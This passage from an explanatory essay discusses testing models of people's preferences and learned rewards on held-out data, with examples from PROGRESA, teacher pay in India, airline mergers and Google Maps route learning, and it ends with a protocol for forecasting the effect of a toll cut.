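Todd and Wolpin ran a similar test in 2006 with data from PROGRESA, the Mexican program that paid families whose children attended school. The government had randomly assigned 506 villages to receive the program or serve as controls. After a year, attendance was 5 to 15 percentage points higher in the villages with payments, depending on the children's age and sex.

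Todd and Wolpin fitted their model only to families without payments. The choices of such families can still reveal how others would respond to a subsidy. Suppose a family has an income of 100 and a daughter who could earn 30, and the program offers 10 if she goes to school. The family will have 110 if she studies and 130 if she works. A family with an income of 110, no subsidy and a daughter who could earn 20 faces the same choice. Researchers can therefore use differences in children's wages to predict the response to a subsidy that nobody in the data received, provided that families don't also feel proud or ashamed of taking part.

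The model predicted that the program would add about half a year to children's completed schooling, which would otherwise average 6.3 years for girls and 6.4 for boys. Researchers who analyzed the experiment without a model of preferences got a similar estimate. The agreement is encouraging, but both estimates are extrapolations because the experiment lasted only two years.

Almost all children attended grades 3 to 5 even without a subsidy. Todd and Wolpin used the model to predict the effect of ending the subsidy for those grades and raising it by about 45% in grades 6 to 9. They calculated that this would cost the same and increase the share of children finishing ninth grade by 3.4 percentage points for girls and 3.8 for boys. The held-out villages don't provide a direct test of this forecast because none of them had that subsidy schedule.

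Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012) held out the control group. In their experiment in rural India, 60 of 120 schools paid teachers according to the days they attended, which the teachers proved with time-stamped photographs. The researchers fitted their model to these schools and predicted teacher attendance in the other 60. If they had fitted it to the ordinary schools and predicted attendance in the paid ones, they couldn't have separated the effect of the money from the effect of the camera. According to Todd and Wolpin, the researchers then used the model to design a pay schedule that would produce the same absence rate for 22% less money.

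Duflo and colleagues also used the ordinary schools to choose among versions of the model, and two versions did about equally well. This was a sensible way to choose, but the schools were then no longer an independent test of the chosen version.

Other held-out tests have gone badly. Todd and Wolpin describe a standard model of household spending, which predicted that Mexican families who received the payments would spend a smaller share of their budget on food, but the families spent a larger share. The researchers suspected that the model failed because the program gave the money to women, who may have had different priorities from their husbands. In Canada, a job-search model predicted fairly well how an earnings supplement would move people from welfare into work in British Columbia but predicted too many moves in New Brunswick.

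### When researchers already know the outcome

Forecasts of ticket prices after airline mergers are one of the clearest failures. Peters (2006) compared simulated prices with the prices that followed real mergers, and Pathak and Shi report that the simulations were inaccurate. A merger simulation combines a model of travelers' preferences with assumptions about airlines' costs and how they compete. An error in any of these could make the predicted price wrong, so the failure is evidence against the combination but not necessarily against the preference model.

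The studies differ in how well they prevent researchers from choosing a model after seeing the answer.

| Test | Data used to fit the model | Did the design prevent hindsight? |
|---|---|---|
| BART | Commuters before the railway | Yes, for forecasts fixed before it opened |
| Boston | Rankings before the reform | Yes, for the softmax model and the rule |
| Mexico | Villages without payments | No, the data on the other villages already existed |
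| India | Schools with attendance pay | No, the held-out schools helped choose the model |
| Airline mergers | Information from before each merger | No, the mergers had already happened |

If the answer is "no", the researchers may still have honestly avoided looking at the held-out data, but readers can't check how many models they tried. Pathak and Shi add that even someone who never opens the data may have heard how a reform turned out and let this influence the model.

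### What Google's 16–24% measures

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports a 16–24% improvement in exact matches from Google's reward with 360 million parameters. A recommended route is an exact match only if the traveler took precisely that route. For driving worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from 42.8% with a hand-tuned formula to 49.6% with the learned reward, a relative gain of 16%. For mopeds, scooters and similar vehicles in nine metropolitan areas, it rose from 44.8% to 55.6%, a gain of about 24%.

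The test trips came from the same two weeks as the training trips, but from different dates. The results are good evidence that the reward predicts what people do on familiar roads under familiar conditions, which is very useful for a route planner. They don't measure how much better off travelers were. If people take a slow road out of habit, the test counts a planner's suggestion of a faster one as an error. The trips also came from people using the app's navigation, so some may have taken a route because the app suggested it.

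The driving results for the nine areas include a real case where two measures of a learned reward conflict. The middle column shows the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gives the recorded trips a higher probability.

| Reward function | Negative log-likelihood | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned formula | – | 42.7% |
| Weighted sum of road features | 3.93 | 45.5% |
| Neural network | 3.59 | 46.3% |
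| Separate value for each road segment | 26.75 | 49.3% |
| Neural network plus segment values | 2.88 | 50.3% |

The separate segment values have by far the worst likelihood of the learned rewards, but they are second best when judged by the single route the app would show. Google's engineers cared about that route, so the exact matches were the better guide for them. The likelihood score of 26.75 would matter more to a city that wanted to predict how traffic would spread over several roads.

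Segment values are also hard to interpret as preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. The learned reward gave that segment a large bonus, which canceled the map's penalty. The bonus need not reflect a preference for the road, and it is useful only while the map is wrong. If someone corrected the map but kept the bonus, the planner could start sending too many people down that road.

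Adding segment values to the neural network accounts for 4.0 of the 7.6 points gained over the hand-tuned formula. These values belong to particular roads, so they can't help on roads that weren't in the training data. Google's engineers also tested rewards learned in one region on trips in other regions, and accuracy fell. They interpret this as a sign of local preferences, but local map errors could also contribute. They acknowledge that the reward will include some things that travelers don't want.

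### A protocol for learned rewards

Suppose the city with the toll bridge announces that it will halve the $4 toll next spring, and a team wants to test its learned reward against the change.

The team should first rehearse by holding out a whole environment, such as another bridge or every day with a discount. A random tenth of all trips would be much easier to predict, because those trips share their tolls, traffic and map errors with the training data. Boston's rehearsal was similarly too easy because the lists of schools stayed the same. Todd and Wolpin cite theoretical work by Schorfheide and Wolpin on modelers whose reward for fit gives them a reason to adjust their models to the data. In its numerical example, a policy maker did best by withholding half the sample and giving the modelers only the treatment group or only the control group. But the remaining data must still identify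 whatever the forecast depends on, so the team can't hold out every day with a different toll.

Next, the team should publish its forecast before the toll changes, along with the fitted model, the quantities it will check and the ranges it expects. Describing the method isn't enough if important choices remain open. The team should publish a simple rival forecast at the same time, such as that nothing changes and 50% of commuters still take the bridge, or that everyone takes the fastest road. If it chose the rival afterwards, it could pick one it already knows it can beat.

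When the results arrive, the team should separate errors in the reward from errors in everything else, because the two can cancel. Suppose the team believed that there would be 10,000 commuters and that they were toll-averse. At a $2 toll and a saving of 10 minutes, it forecast that 73% of them, or about 7,300 people, would take the bridge. If there were actually 13,300 commuters, and they were bridge-averse, so that only 55% crossed, the bridge would still count about 7,300 crossings.

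Rerunning the forecast with the right number of commuters gives about 9,700 crossings, which reveals the error in the reward. The same step revealed the simple rule's error in Boston. For a route planner, the team should also substitute the actual traffic and road closures, and for a chatbot, the actual mix of prompts. It can then refit the reward to data from after the change. If the forecasts improve a lot, the old reward was probably at fault. If they hardly improve, as in Boston, the remaining error comes from other inputs, chance, or something that no reward of that form can represent.

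The team should keep the intermediate results, because the size of each part depends on the order of the substitutions. Correcting the number of commuters adds 2,400 crossings to the forecast if the team does it first, but only 1,800 if the team corrects the share first.

Finally, the team should check whether errors in the forecast would have changed the decision. If the city was choosing among tolls of $1, $2 and $3, the team can rank them using the published forecast, rank them again using the refitted model and the actual inputs, and then calculate the regret from following the first ranking. This regret estimate still relies on a model for the tolls nobody tried, as Boston's did for the rejected plans. Trying a second toll would let the team replace some of the model's estimates with observed counts.

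One change is also only one test of a forecast, however many people it affects. The new language test and the misread records affected many of Boston's 14 neighborhoods at once, so the neighborhoods don't count as 14 separate tests. A team that forecasts the effects of a toll cut well should also publish a forecast for the next change, preferably a different kind of change, such as a closed lane or a new ferry.
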